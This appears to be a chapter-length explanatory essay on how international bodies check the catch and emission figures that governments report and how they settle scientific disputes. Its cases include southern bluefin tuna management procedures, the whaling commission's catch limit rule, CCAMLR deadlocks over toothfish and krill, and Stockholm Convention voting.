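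The review did not establish who had caught the tuna, according to Fisheries New Zealand's *Southern Bluefin Tuna (STN)*. Australia's fisheries minister nonetheless told World Fishing that the review had confirmed "a Japanese overcatch of up to 178,000 tonnes". Japan acknowledged a substantial unreported catch for 2005, and the commission cut Japan's quota by about half. The committee's scientists assumed that Japanese longliners had taken much of the remaining unreported catch. The commission kept the full market report confidential, so outsiders could not check how the reviewers reached their estimates.

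Japan in turn accused Australia of exceeding its limit. Australian boats catch young tuna alive and tow them to farms in cages, so nobody weighs the whole catch when the boats take it. If the official estimate of their weight at capture is too low, the fish will later appear to have grown implausibly fast, so Japan used trade data to analyse growth on the farms. The 2006 farm review tested a real weakness in Australia's figures, but the weakness does not show how much extra tuna the boats took.

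Scientists had to add the unreported catches to the catch history, which meant that the stock had once been larger or had grown faster than they thought. They also had to ask whether catch per unit effort, their main measure of abundance, was wrong. If crews had caught the unreported tuna on hooks they reported, the true catch rates were higher than the logbooks showed, but the measure could still be sound if they had used unreported hooks.

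Observer records did not settle how much of the missing southern bluefin tuna came from the reported fishing effort. Observers on Japanese boats in the 1990s saw catch rates similar to those in the logbooks, and boats without observers reported similar rates. To explain all the missing tuna, the true rates would have had to be two to three times higher. Polacheck and Davies suggest that crews may have fished in closed seasons or recorded southern bluefin as bigeye, which looks similar when frozen and gutted. The committee thought it most realistic that between 25 and 75 per cent of the missing fish came from the reported effort. This left a wide range of possible trends for a stock that was already at a historically low level.

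### A banned gas in the air

Even if a country hides its production of a banned gas, other countries can still measure the gas in the air. Manufacturers once used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments ended its production worldwide by 2010. Old foam and equipment still leak the gas, so scientists expected emissions to fall slowly.

Scientists can calculate emissions without asking manufacturers what they produced. The atmosphere holds about 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and about 2% of it breaks down each year. Without new emissions, the total would fall by about 100,000 tonnes a year. If it falls by only 30,000 tonnes, factories and old products must have released about 70,000 tonnes.

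In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. This meant that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, although governments were reporting almost no production. Measurements near the source could show exactly where the gas was coming from, which the global total could not.

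Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used data from monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. CFC-11 levels jumped at both stations when polluted air passed over, and the jumps had grown since 2012. The scientists used weather data to trace the air back to its source, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. According to Nature Asia's summary, CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei, and was probably due to new, unreported production.

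Emissions from China explained about 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The rest may have come from places too far from any monitoring station to be detected. According to The Conversation (2019), the study exposed gaps in the network for detecting regional emissions.

The air measurements could not show which industry was responsible either. University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas. Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal factories. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise. Forecasts of the ozone layer's recovery had assumed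 that production had ended, so continued cheating would have made them too optimistic.

### What each check can detect

Fisheries commissions and chemical treaties now use several ways to check what governments report, and each has different blind spots.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Observers on board | False entries for catches they watch, including species and size | Boats without observers, and catches that crews or observers conceal |
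| Trade and market records | A large gap between sales and reported catches | Which fleet took the fish and where; sales outside the recorded markets |
| Catch documents | Fish that arrive for sale without matching papers | Fish thrown back at sea, and false papers that agree with each other |
| Surveys independent of industry | Changes in a stock that reported catches do not explain | Who or what caused the change, and fish outside the survey area |
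| Remote measurement | Boats in closed areas, or unexpected gas emissions | What a boat has caught, which factory is responsible, and unmonitored regions |

Observers provide the most detail, but their value depends on how many boats carry them and who employs them. New Zealand had observers on nearly all the Japanese longliners in its waters. Observers watched 9.5 per cent of the net hauls that supplied Australia's tuna farms in 2005–06, according to Australian figures published by the southern bluefin commission (CCSBT 2006). Even complete coverage of the legal fleet misses illegal fishing. Every legal boat fishing for Antarctic toothfish carries an observer, but poachers took large catches in the fishery's early years.

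Market records are harder for a fishing crew to manipulate because other businesses keep them for their own reasons. They can reveal years of cheating, but only after the fish have been caught. Catch documents can expose cheating sooner if they follow every fish from the boat to the buyer. The southern bluefin commission's old trade documents tracked imports, so they could miss tuna that Japanese boats landed at home. In 2010 the commission introduced documents that also covered domestic landings, with a numbered tag on each fish. ICCAT also uses catch documents for Atlantic bluefin tuna.

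Surveys give scientists a measure of the stock that does not depend on fishers keeping honest logbooks. Papers for the CCSBT's *11th Meeting of the Scientific Committee, incorporating the Extended Scientific Committee* (2006) include an Australian proposal to keep counting young southern bluefin from aircraft over the Great Australian Bight. Such a survey can detect a fall in the number of young fish, but not illegal catches of adults elsewhere. It also costs money every year, while the committee gets the fleet's logbooks for almost nothing.

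Combining these methods makes cheating harder because a falsified logbook can be checked against observer reports, market data and surveys. Polacheck and Davies contrast the lack of checks on tuna data with the independent audits required for company accounts. They ask when scientists should refuse to give advice based on unreliable figures. If scientists refused, a commission would have to set its limit without any assessment, and committees have generally preferred to use the data they have. But an assessment that uses only the official catch rules out any higher figure. After the 2006 reviews, the southern bluefin committee instead tested several possible catch histories, including different assumptions about how the missing fish had affected catch rates.

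## Settling disputes over data and models

Scientists who agree on every figure in a data set can still give a commission opposite advice, because the data never cover everything that matters. Suppose an ocean has 100 equal squares. In one year, boats fish in 60 squares and catch five tuna per thousand hooks. Ten years later, they fish in 40 squares and catch six per thousand hooks. Scientists have to make an assumption about the squares that nobody fished in each year. If those squares hold as many tuna as the fished ones, the stock has grown by 20 per cent (from 5 × 100 to 6 × 100). If they are empty, it has shrunk by 20 per cent (from 5 × 60 to 6 × 40). Depending on which assumption they make, scientists using the same logbooks could recommend a larger catch or a smaller one.

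### The southern bluefin tuna dispute

In the 1990s, Japan disagreed with Australia and New Zealand over scientific forecasts of whether southern bluefin tuna would recover under the existing catch limit. The three governments agreed that the stock was severely depleted and at its lowest level on record. Their commission wanted the breeding stock to return to its 1980 level by 2020. Japanese scientists thought the chances were good, and Japan wanted to catch more. Scientists from Australia and New Zealand were much less hopeful.

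The forecasts differed mainly because the two sides made different assumptions about fish that nobody had counted. Japanese boats had stopped fishing in many areas where they once caught southern bluefin. Japan's scientists believed that plenty of tuna remained there, while the other side gave more weight to the possibility that few did. The scientists also disagreed about how many young fish were joining the stock, whether more juveniles were dying, and what the changing sizes of the fish in the catch meant. Small differences like these add up in a forecast of more than 20 years. Neither side knew at the time how much tuna was missing from the catch record, a problem that came to light only in 2006.

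The scientific committee of the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) could not resolve the dispute by itself. Under its terms of reference, the committee can report majority and minority views but can make recommendations only by consensus. The commission also needed unanimity to set a catch limit, and by 1998 its members could no longer agree on one.

Japan proposed an experiment in which its boats would fish in the abandoned areas. The size of the catch would help show whose assumption was closer to the truth. But Japan wanted to take these fish on top of its normal quota. It argued that the extra catch would do no further harm and that the experiment was needed to assess how well the stock could recover. Australia and New Zealand replied that the extra catch could endanger the stock. Each side judged the risk from its own forecast, so the scientists also disagreed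 about whether the experiment was safe.

Japan went ahead with a pilot programme in 1998 and planned three more years of experimental fishing. In July 1999 Australia and New Zealand began arbitration under the Convention on the Law of the Sea. They also asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to stop the experiment until the arbitrators could hear the case. According to the tribunal's order, ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), Japan maintained that the dispute was scientific rather than legal. It asked for six months of negotiations, after which a panel of independent scientists would settle any remaining disagreements. Australia and New Zealand called John Beddington of Imperial College London as an expert witness, and Japan's lawyers cross-examined him.

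The tribunal ruled on 27 August that the dispute also involved points of law. It admitted that it could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence", but decided that the poor state of the stock made temporary measures urgent. By 18 votes to 4, the judges held each country to the last catch allocation that all three had accepted: 6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand. By 20 votes to 2, they barred experimental fishing unless the other parties agreed to it or the country counted the catch against its own allocation. Without that agreement, Japan could still test its theory by giving up some of its ordinary catch, but it could not use an experiment to catch more fish.

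The order lasted less than a year. In August 2000 the arbitrators decided by four votes to one that they had no jurisdiction, because the 1993 southern bluefin convention did not allow one party to force the others into binding arbitration. They revoked the tribunal's order without ruling on the science.

The governments then tried something closer to Japan's proposal, appointing an independent chair for the scientific committee and a small advisory panel of outside stock assessment specialists. The tuna panel joined the national scientists in their meetings, helped them look for agreement, and could add its own views to their reports, whereas the whaling commission's Committee of Three had produced its own estimates and handed them to governments. This gave the tuna commission an informed opinion from people with no fleet to protect, even when the national scientists still disagreed.

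An outside panel can judge only the work that reaches it. Polacheck (2012), in *Politics and independent scientific advice in RFMO processes*, describes a paper that was withdrawn from the scientific meetings of two fisheries commissions, largely for political reasons. According to FERU's *Commercially valuable fish species hit red list* (2011), a summary by a Canadian fisheries research group, the paper came from Australia's national research agency, where Polacheck worked, and was meant for a subgroup of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission. Polacheck argues that outsiders could not detect such an incident from a committee's published reports. From his own experience, he believes political interference is relatively common, but he acknowledges there is very little documentation of how often it happens. He sees no simple reform that would prevent it.

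### How a management procedure works

The southern bluefin scientists eventually stopped trying to agree on a single model and looked for a way of setting catches that would work tolerably well whichever model was right. The result was a management procedure, a rule that turns specified data into a catch limit and that scientists test by simulation before a commission agrees to it. CCSBT says it took this approach after its decision-making broke down. Its members disagreed about how to resolve the uncertainty about the stock and, even with scientific advice, had no agreed basis for setting a limit.

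An invented example shows why a rule can succeed where a fixed number fails. It uses the equation from the discussion of false catch reports, in which r is the growth rate of a small stock. Two camps agree that the unfished stock was 1,000 tonnes. The optimists think that 300 tonnes remain and that r is 0.4, while the pessimists think that 150 tonnes remain and that r is 0.2. The commission considers three options:

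- a fixed catch of 50 tonnes a year;
- a fixed catch of 20 tonnes a year;
- a catch of 40 tonnes in the first year, which then goes up by 10 per cent after every year in which a survey shows the stock growing and down by 20 per cent after every year in which it shrinks.

| Option | If the optimists are right: stock after 10 years | Total catch | If the pessimists are right: stock after 10 years | Total catch |
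|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 50 tonnes | 731 tonnes | 500 tonnes | None; fleets wipe it out in the fifth year | About 230 tonnes |
| Fixed 20 tonnes | 899 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 251 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Adjustable catch | 616 tonnes | 637 tonnes | 133 tonnes | 243 tonnes |

A fixed catch of 50 tonnes would be disastrous for the stock if the pessimists are right, while a fixed catch of 20 tonnes would waste most of the potential catch if they are wrong. The adjustable catch avoids both outcomes without requiring the commission to decide in advance which camp to believe. But if the pessimists are right, the stock still ends up slightly smaller than it began, so a commission that wanted it to recover would have to start with a lower catch or make deeper cuts. Scientists can find this out through computer simulations before fishing begins.

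Real tests follow the same logic in far more detail. Scientists first build a set of operating models, which are simulated fisheries that make different assumptions but all fit the records reasonably well. The CCSBT set covers the range of stock histories and fishing behaviour that its scientists consider plausible. Scientists who lose the argument over which model is best can still have their preferred model included in the set.

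The computer then takes one of these simulated stocks and generates the survey results and catch rates that scientists would have collected from it, including random errors. The rule calculates a catch limit from these data alone. The computer removes the catch, moves the stock forward a year and repeats the process, usually over several simulated decades. Scientists run the exercise many times for each model and each candidate rule. They can tell the commission how often the stock recovers, how much the fleets catch and how sharply the limit changes from one period to the next.

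No rule is best on all of these. A cautious one rebuilds the stock sooner but reduces the fleets' catch. A rule that responds quickly to bad news will also respond to random errors in a survey, which makes it hard for companies to plan. The commission has to state its aim, such as a 70 per cent chance that the stock will reach a certain size by a certain year. Scientists then adjust the constants in the rule until it meets that aim in the simulations, a step they call tuning. Once the commission has adopted the rule, the committee feeds in new data on a fixed schedule and reports the resulting catch limit. Scientists can still disagree about which model is right without delaying the limit.

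### The two southern bluefin procedures

According to CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)*, work on a rule for setting southern bluefin tuna catch limits began in 2002, and the commission adopted the rule in 2011. The discovery of unreported catches during that work forced the scientists to revise their models. The rule, known as the Bali Procedure, guided the catch limits for 2012 to 2020. The commission adopted its successor, the Cape Town Procedure, in 2019 and has used it for limits from 2021 onwards.

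The Cape Town Procedure uses three kinds of data, two of them genetic. To estimate the number of young fish, scientists take a tiny piece of tissue from live two-year-old tuna and release the fish. A year later they sample three-year-olds from the catch and look for matching DNA. In the 2017 round they sampled 6,480 young fish and then 11,932 older ones, and found 67 matches. That implies a whole cohort of about 1.15 million fish (6,480 × 11,932 ÷ 67). The fish carry no physical tag that crews could conceal.

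The second kind of data comes from family relationships. Every young tuna has two parents. If a stock has a million equally fertile adults, and scientists sample 1,000 of them along with 1,000 young fish, they should find about two parent-offspring pairs (2 × 1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000). If they find four pairs, there are probably only half a million adults. Scientists sample the adults at an Indonesian port near the spawning grounds and the juveniles in Australia. They also look for half-siblings among the juveniles. If they rarely find half-siblings born many years apart, adults are probably dying quickly. The 2020 analysis included 6,969 adults and 13,833 juveniles, according to CCSBT.

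The third signal is catch per unit effort from Japanese longliners, the measure at the centre of the 1990s dispute. The scientists still use it, but now alongside the other two, and the genetic estimates do not depend on the fishing effort that crews record in their logbooks.

The rule combines the three in a short formula:

new limit = old limit × (1 + a + b) × c

Here a depends on catch rates, b on the trend in the number of breeding adults, and c on the number of young fish. If the average estimate of two-year-olds is between 1 million and 2.6 million, c equals 1 and has no effect. It falls steeply below that range and rises slowly above it. The estimates from the first three tagging rounds, weighted by their number of matches, average about 1.3 million, so c was 1 when the scientists first ran the rule in 2020.

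Catch rates also have a middle range, from 0.45 to 1.42 on a relative scale, in which a is zero. Suppose the four-year average falls to 0.36, a fifth below the bottom of the range. With the stock well below its target, a is 0.9 × −0.2, or −0.18. If the adults are increasing at exactly the rate the rule requires, b is zero. With c at 1, a limit of 20,000 tonnes would fall by 18 per cent to 16,400. But any change must be between 100 and 3,000 tonnes, so the new limit would be 17,000. Each limit lasts three years.

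The scientists tuned the formula to give the stock a 50 per cent chance of reaching 30 per cent of its original breeding capacity by 2035. The formula also had to meet an older target from the Bali Procedure, a 70 per cent chance of reaching 20 per cent by the same year.

Because no simulation can cover everything, the commission agreed in advance on when it could set the result aside. CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* requires the scientific committee to check every year for "exceptional circumstances", which might include a survey result outside the range that the scientists tested, missing data, or catches above the limit. If the committee finds any, it must judge how serious they are and advise the commission on whether to change the limit. The committee also carries out a full stock assessment every three years and reviews the rule itself every six. The document warns against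 using these provisions for small adjustments, or "tinkering". Australia and Japan had been on opposite sides of a court case in 1999, but CCSBT's *The Cape Town Procedure specification* records that they jointly submitted the paper on these provisions to the committee in 2020.

Scientists use the full assessment to check whether the stock is recovering as expected, not to calculate the catch limit. A scientist who wins an argument about the assessment therefore can't use that to get the home fleet a few hundred extra tonnes.

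The stock has recovered well under the two procedures, growing from about 5 per cent of its original breeding capacity in 2010 to about 20 per cent in 2020. In its 2026 assessment, CCSBT puts it at 28 per cent, with a range of 21 to 37 per cent, compared with 23 per cent in the 2023 assessment. The stock is now at about the level that would produce the maximum sustainable yield, though the range is very wide, from 63 to 159 per cent of that level. The published summary describes these ranges inconsistently, as 95 per cent intervals in the text and as 10th to 90th percentiles in the table. If the table is right, the true values are much more likely to lie outside the ranges.

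The procedures probably account for only part of the recovery. Japan's quota had already fallen by about half after the unreported catches were discovered, and a stock will recover faster when fleets stop taking thousands of tonnes that nobody counts. The procedures clearly changed how governments make decisions. Governments that once could not agree on any limit have based every limit since 2012 on a calculated one.

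The most recent decision also tested the provisions for exceptional circumstances. In 2025 the rule raised the limit by the most it allows, to 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029. A year later the committee found that the Japanese catch rate for 2025 was high enough to count as exceptional. It kept its advice because catch rates were rising and it considered the risk to the stock low. CCSBT reports that the commission accepted the limit. Rising catch rates are weak reassurance about the unusually high 2025 figure, since both come from the same boats. But the committee had calculated the limit before that figure existed, so the figure had not inflated it, and the full assessment also showed the stock growing.

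Other tuna commissions have followed. ICCAT (2022) adopted a management procedure for Atlantic bluefin tuna, noting that it had often struggled to decide on a catch limit from its scientists' advice. The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission adopted one for bigeye tuna the same year.

### The whaling commission's catch limit rule

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) developed a rule of this kind well before the tuna commissions did. When governments agreed to pause commercial whaling in 1982, one stated reason was that scientists could not calculate safe catch limits with existing methods. *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission* (Hammond and Donovan, 2024) describes the eight years of work that followed. The scientific committee tested several competing rules on simulated whale populations. Some tests assumed that whalers had reported only half their past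 catches, and others assumed that disasters sometimes killed half the population. In 1991 the committee chose a rule proposed by the British scientist Justin Cooke.

Huseby and Aldrin (2006), in *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm*, give the formula, with the constants in typical use:

L = 3μ(D − 0.54)P if D is above 0.54

L = 0 if D is 0.54 or below

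L is the number of whales that whalers may catch in a year, and P is the number alive now. D is P divided by the number alive before whaling began, so a population at half its original size has a D of 0.5. μ (mu) is productivity, or how quickly the population can replace its losses, and usually lies between 0 and 0.05. All catching stops when D is below 0.54, and the 3 determines how quickly the catch limit rises above that level.

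Suppose there are 100,000 whales, the population is at 70 per cent of its original size, and μ is 0.02. The limit is then 3 × 0.02 × (0.70 − 0.54) × 100,000, or 960 whales. If the population were at 60 per cent, the limit would fall to 360.

This limit is cautious under the population model behind the rule, in which a population grows each year by 1.4184 × μ × P × (1 − D²) before any catch. In the example, annual growth is about 1,447 whales, and whalers could take only two-thirds of that, so the population would continue to grow. The limit equals annual growth when the population is at about 75 per cent of its original size, so the rule lets whalers reduce the population only when it is above that level and lets it increase when it is below.

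The figure of 960 is right only if scientists know μ, D and P exactly, which they never do. Under the full rule, they calculate a limit for every combination of values that fits the data to some degree. The official limit is the figure that has about a 41 per cent chance of being above the correct one.

The catch limit is zero if there is more than a 41 per cent chance that the whale population is at or below 54 per cent of its original size. Poor data therefore tend to reduce the catch, which gives whaling countries a reason to pay for better surveys. The rule also allows for the possibility that surveys overstate the number of whales by up to two-thirds. It gives survey results much less weight than standard statistics would, so that one unusually high count cannot raise the limit much.

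The rule needs only past catch figures and survey estimates of the number of whales. It does not use catch rates or the ages of dead whales, both of which had caused trouble in the 1950s and 1960s. Correcting the false Soviet figures mattered because the rule relies on old catch records.

The commission accepted the rule but has never used it to allow commercial whaling. Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, resigned in 1993 when the commission declined to adopt the rule. The commission adopted it in 1994, on the condition that governments first agree on a wider scheme to enforce the limits. IWC (1999) confirms that the commission would not consider any limit above zero until it had settled matters such as inspectors and observers. This was a reasonable demand after decades of Soviet cheating. A 1998 resolution, reproduced by IWC, also made the calculated limit cover all whales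 that people kill, including those that drown in fishing nets or die in collisions with ships.

Talks on the wider scheme reached an impasse in 2006. The scientists had answered the objection that safe limits were impossible to calculate, but many governments opposed commercial whaling mainly on principle. The commission does use similar procedures, designed for each hunt, to set limits for aboriginal subsistence whaling.

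Japan left the whaling convention and resumed commercial whaling in July 2019. *Revision of the catch limit for western North Pacific common minke whales*, by Japan's RMP Team, explains that a group of Japanese specialists now calculates the limits in line with the commission's rule, and that outside scientists review the results. In 2021, a review published by the Fisheries Agency of Japan found that a proposed limit of 167 minke whales, with two restrictions on where whalers could hunt, was consistent with the rule. Anyone with the data can check such a calculation, but a country that acts alone also chooses the data and the reviewers.

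### Objections to setting limits by rule

A rule that performs well in simulations can still fail if the real stock behaves in a way that nobody simulated. The southern bluefin scientists faced this problem when they learned how much of the catch was missing. Supporters of management procedures reply that a traditional assessment has the same weakness and usually relies on fewer models, and they point to the yearly checks for exceptional circumstances. But those checks depend on the committee's willingness to act. CCSBT reports that an aerial survey in 2012 found very few young fish, right at the edge of the tested range. The committee left the catch limit alone because the Bali Procedure had coped with low numbers of young fish in simulations. It found exceptional circumstances in other years too, both good and bad, and never recommended overriding the procedure's limit. The stock's recovery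 suggests that this restraint did no serious harm, but nobody yet knows whether the committee would step in quickly during a real collapse.

That question matters more because each change is limited to 3,000 tonnes. The limit protects fishing companies from sudden cuts caused by a bad survey, but it would also slow a cut that the stock urgently needed.

Critics can also object that the tuning hides political choices inside technical constants. Setting a target of a 50 per cent chance of recovery by 2035 means choosing how much risk to accept and how much catch to give up, and scientific evidence cannot settle whether 50 per cent is the right figure. The whaling rule is an even clearer case. The commission tuned it so that populations would settle at about 72 per cent of their original size. Norway, which objected to the moratorium and still hunts minke whales, later allowed itself larger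 catches by lowering this target to 60 per cent for its own quotas. Both versions use the same formula, and few people outside the field would notice the difference.

Defenders reply that governments make these choices under any system. When they haggle over a catch limit every year, nobody has to say how much risk the result involves. A management procedure requires them to choose and write down a target and a probability. This reply is convincing for the southern bluefin commission, which publishes both figures in plain language along with every constant in the formula, but less so where a government can change the tuning by itself.

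The most practical objection is cost. The first southern bluefin procedure took nine years to develop, and the commission has to pay for tissue samples and genetic analysis every year. A poor commission that manages a less valuable fish might not be able to afford this. A procedure can use much simpler data, as the whaling rule does, but fewer data usually mean lower catches for the same level of risk. Scientists can use the simulations to estimate the value of each survey by testing how the rule would perform without it. The southern bluefin commission plans a similar exercise in 2027, when its scientists will review the Cape Town Procedure and set out what the commission would lose by running smaller or less frequent surveys.

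## Agreeing the text while governments have a stake

Governments can refuse a catch limit even when scientists have calculated it by an agreed rule. In October 2021 the scientists who advise on Antarctic fishing agreed that they had assessed the toothfish around South Georgia in the usual way and applied the usual rule correctly, but they could not recommend a catch limit because Russia would not accept that the rule was cautious enough.

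### Five ways to close a report

Scientific bodies finish their reports under different rules, which give different people the power to keep a finding out.

| Way of closing the text | Who can stop a finding | What happens to the disagreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any member | The members drop the finding or soften it | Recommendations of the southern bluefin tuna committee |
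| Consensus with recorded views | Any member can stop joint advice, but not a record of what the others think | Both views appear in the report | Scientific committee for Antarctic marine life |
| Two-thirds vote | Just over a third of those voting | The majority view becomes the committee's view | Stockholm Convention review committee |
| Line-by-line approval by governments | In practice, any determined government | The finding may survive only in the longer report | IPCC summaries for policymakers |
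| Authors' discretion | The authors | Authors answer reviewers but keep the last word | Science panel of the Montreal Protocol |

Suppose nine scientists on a committee of ten think fleets can safely take 10,000 tonnes of fish, while the tenth, whose country owns most of the boats, thinks they can take 20,000. Under strict consensus, the nine must persuade the tenth or settle for a statement all ten can sign, such as a warning that catches should not rise. If the committee records both views, readers learn how the scientists split, but the fisheries commission gets no joint recommendation. A vote produces a recommendation of 10,000 tonnes. If governments approve the summary line by line, they may keep the number out of it and leave it in a chapter that few ministers will read. Authors with full discretion can put the number wherever they like, but a government that had no part in the text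 can more easily disown it.

A majority is not always right to outvote a lone dissenter. Recording both views protects dissenters like the Dutch whale scientist E. J. Slijper, who was right to question his colleagues' age readings, but it also gives governments an easy way to prevent advice they dislike.

### Toothfish at South Georgia

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) needs consensus for every decision of substance, which in practice means that no member formally objects. This worked fairly well for decades. Goldsworthy (2022), in *Consensus decision-making in CCAMLR*, tracked the proposals that members submitted between 1982 and 2019 and found that governments accepted most of them, usually after amendments and within two meetings. Others took much longer. In 1998, members first discussed putting scientific observers on every krill boat.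 They accepted a target of half coverage about a decade later, and in 2016 agreed to reach full coverage by the 2021 season. But Goldsworthy found that the commission had no procedure to fall back on when one or two members would not accept a proposal.

The South Georgia dispute exposed that gap. *Assessment of Patagonian Toothfish (Dissostichus eleginoides) in Subarea 48.3* (Earl and Readdy, 2021) estimated that the stock was at 47 per cent of its unfished level. The commission's rule for toothfish allows the largest constant catch that should leave the breeding stock at half its unfished size after 35 years, with no more than a 10 per cent chance of it falling below a fifth of that unfished size during that time. For South Georgia this came to 2,072 tonnes a year, after allowing for the fish that marine mammals take from the hooks.

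Russia called for the toothfish fishery at South Georgia to close, according to CCAMLR's *Report of the Fortieth Meeting of the Scientific Committee* (2021). Russian scientists argued that toothfish can live for 50 years, so a healthy catch should contain fish of many ages and sizes, as catches of a related species in the Ross Sea did. They said boats at South Georgia depended on fish that had only recently joined the stock.

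The other scientists replied that fishing always reduces the share of large fish, and that South Georgia boats caught no more immature fish than boats in the commission's other toothfish fisheries. The Ross Sea species also grows much larger. Russia had combined data from several sources without standardising them, and the committee found no steady fall in the size at which the fish matured. Russia's question was fair, because a catch full of immature fish can be a warning sign. But Russia had been making the same case since 2018 without addressing these answers, and one of its scientists accepted the same rule in the other assessed fisheries.

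The committee recorded two views, Russia's and that of all other members. Without agreement that the rule was cautious, the committee could not give consensus advice on any stock that depended on the rule, including the large Ross Sea stock. It instead noted, for each stock, the catch that "would be consistent with" the rule and the best available science. Readers of the report could find each figure and see who disputed it, although the committee had not recommended it.

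When the commission met later that month, it set no limit for South Georgia. CCAMLR records that many members called this the first time anyone had blocked the limit for an established fishery. New Zealand told the meeting that scientists had rerun the models overnight with more cautious assumptions and that the numbers had barely changed. Britain said Russia had refused an outside review of its paper and had used the same limit as a bargaining chip in 2019. Britain had its own stake because it governs South Georgia and licenses the boats. Argentina also claims the islands and considers British licences there illegal.

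Fishing continued despite the dispute. In January 2026, a few months after the commission had again failed to agree on a limit, the South Georgia government invited applications for that year's toothfish licences, according to MercoPress' *South Georgia opens license application for 2026 toothfish fisheries* (2026). One government now makes the decision that members used to make together. Members again failed to agree on a limit in autumn 2026, according to Fishnews' Russian trade report *Россия отстаивала свои интересы на сессии АНТКОМ* ("Russia defended its interests at the CCAMLR session").

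Consensus also lets one member stop research that might settle a disagreement. Australia, France, Japan, South Korea and Spain want to resume a joint toothfish study off East Antarctica that stopped after 2018. Russia insists all the boats use the same type of fishing line. The other countries say the boats can use different types and the study can correct for the difference. At the 2025 meeting, the argument centred on the phrase "calibration/standardisation" in the commission's rules. The secretariat said the slash meant "or", which favoured the five countries, but Russia still did not agree to the study.

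Scientists may also face pressure outside meetings. Ukraine told the 2025 meeting that Russian authorities in occupied Crimea had imprisoned Leonid Pshenichnov, a biologist who had served on its delegation for decades, on charges related to that work. Several governments demanded his release.

### The krill measure that expired

The krill dispute shows how much depends on what happens when governments fail to agree. Krill are small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat. In the Atlantic part of the Southern Ocean, fishing must stop for the season once boats have caught 620,000 tonnes, a limit known as the trigger level. In 2009 governments adopted a second measure, which divided that total among four areas so that the fleet would not take it all from the same animals' feeding grounds.

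The second measure had an expiry date, and members had to agree to each extension. China and Russia blocked the renewal in 2024, according to *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024). The trigger level remained, but boats could now catch the whole amount in one place.

CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025) puts the catch in the first season after the measure expired at 4,917 tonnes over the trigger level. About 58 per cent of the catch, or roughly 362,000 tonnes, came from the area around the Antarctic Peninsula, where the measure would have allowed 155,000 tonnes. The scientific committee advised that the trigger level alone was not precautionary and that governments urgently needed to spread the catch across areas again.

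China replied that boats naturally gather where krill are plentiful and that the concentrated fishing had done no ecological harm. Russia wanted scientists to define measurable signs of harm before governments divided up the catch. Both were asking for evidence of damage, but the committee was applying the precautionary approach, which calls for restraint while the effects are uncertain. Breeding penguins, for example, cannot travel far from their colonies, so a shortage of krill nearby could hurt them even if the ocean as a whole has plenty. Tina Schoolmeester, who led a report on krill management, makes this point in The New Indian Express' *Antarctic krill fishing*. The same article says that large surveys in 2000 and 2019 found fairly stable krill biomass, but that scientists know little about how quickly krill move in to replace those that boats remove.

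The fishing countries have a case for a larger total. Governments set the trigger level by adding up the highest past catches in each area, without using an estimate of how much krill there was. It is about 11 per cent of the overall catch limit of 5.61 million tonnes, and less than 1 per cent of the krill that the 2019 survey estimated, as The Fish Site points out. The scientific committee judged that a limit of 668,101 tonnes for the Peninsula area alone was based on the best available science, but members could not agree on how to put it into effect.

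In 2025 Norway proposed raising the trigger level to 1.2 million tonnes. Norwegian boats took 63.8 per cent of the krill catch in the decade to 2024, followed by Chinese boats with 18 per cent, according to Daily Maverick's *The krill crisis* (2026). Chile said it would accept an increase only if governments also created a protected area off the Peninsula, which China and Russia opposed, so each side could block what the other wanted. Members also could not agree to bring back the expired measure for one more season.

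Fishing reached the trigger level again on 12 August 2026. UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* reports that governments again failed to agree on new krill rules or protected areas at the commission's meeting that October. According to Fishnews, Russia's fisheries institute said fleets could again take the full 620,000 tonnes in any part of the region in the 2026–27 season. The institute argued that the plans for spreading the catch rested on an unproven hypothesis about harm to the ecosystem.

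Consensus did restrain fishing in one respect, because the trigger level has no expiry date and Norway could not raise it without every member's agreement. The rule for spreading the catch did expire, so countries that disliked it only had to wait. One or two members would find it much harder to remove a measure that stays in force until governments replace it.

### Voting on chemicals

The review committee of the Stockholm Convention on long-lived toxic chemicals must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. When all 31 members vote, a recommendation needs 21 votes, so 11 members can block it.

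The committee used this power on endosulfan, a pesticide that India manufactured and wanted to keep using. It recommended a worldwide ban in 2010 despite opposition from the Indian member, and the treaty's conference of governments agreed to one in 2011, with temporary exemptions for certain crops and pests. The conference can also vote as a last resort, by a three-quarters majority. It first did so in 2015, when it listed the wood preservative pentachlorophenol over India's objections.

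A vote prevents one country from blocking a finding, but the majority can still be wrong. The majority also has limited power over a country it outvotes, because governments can decline to be bound when the conference adds a chemical to the treaty. The conference listed endosulfan despite India's opposition, but the ban's success still depended on India's cooperation.

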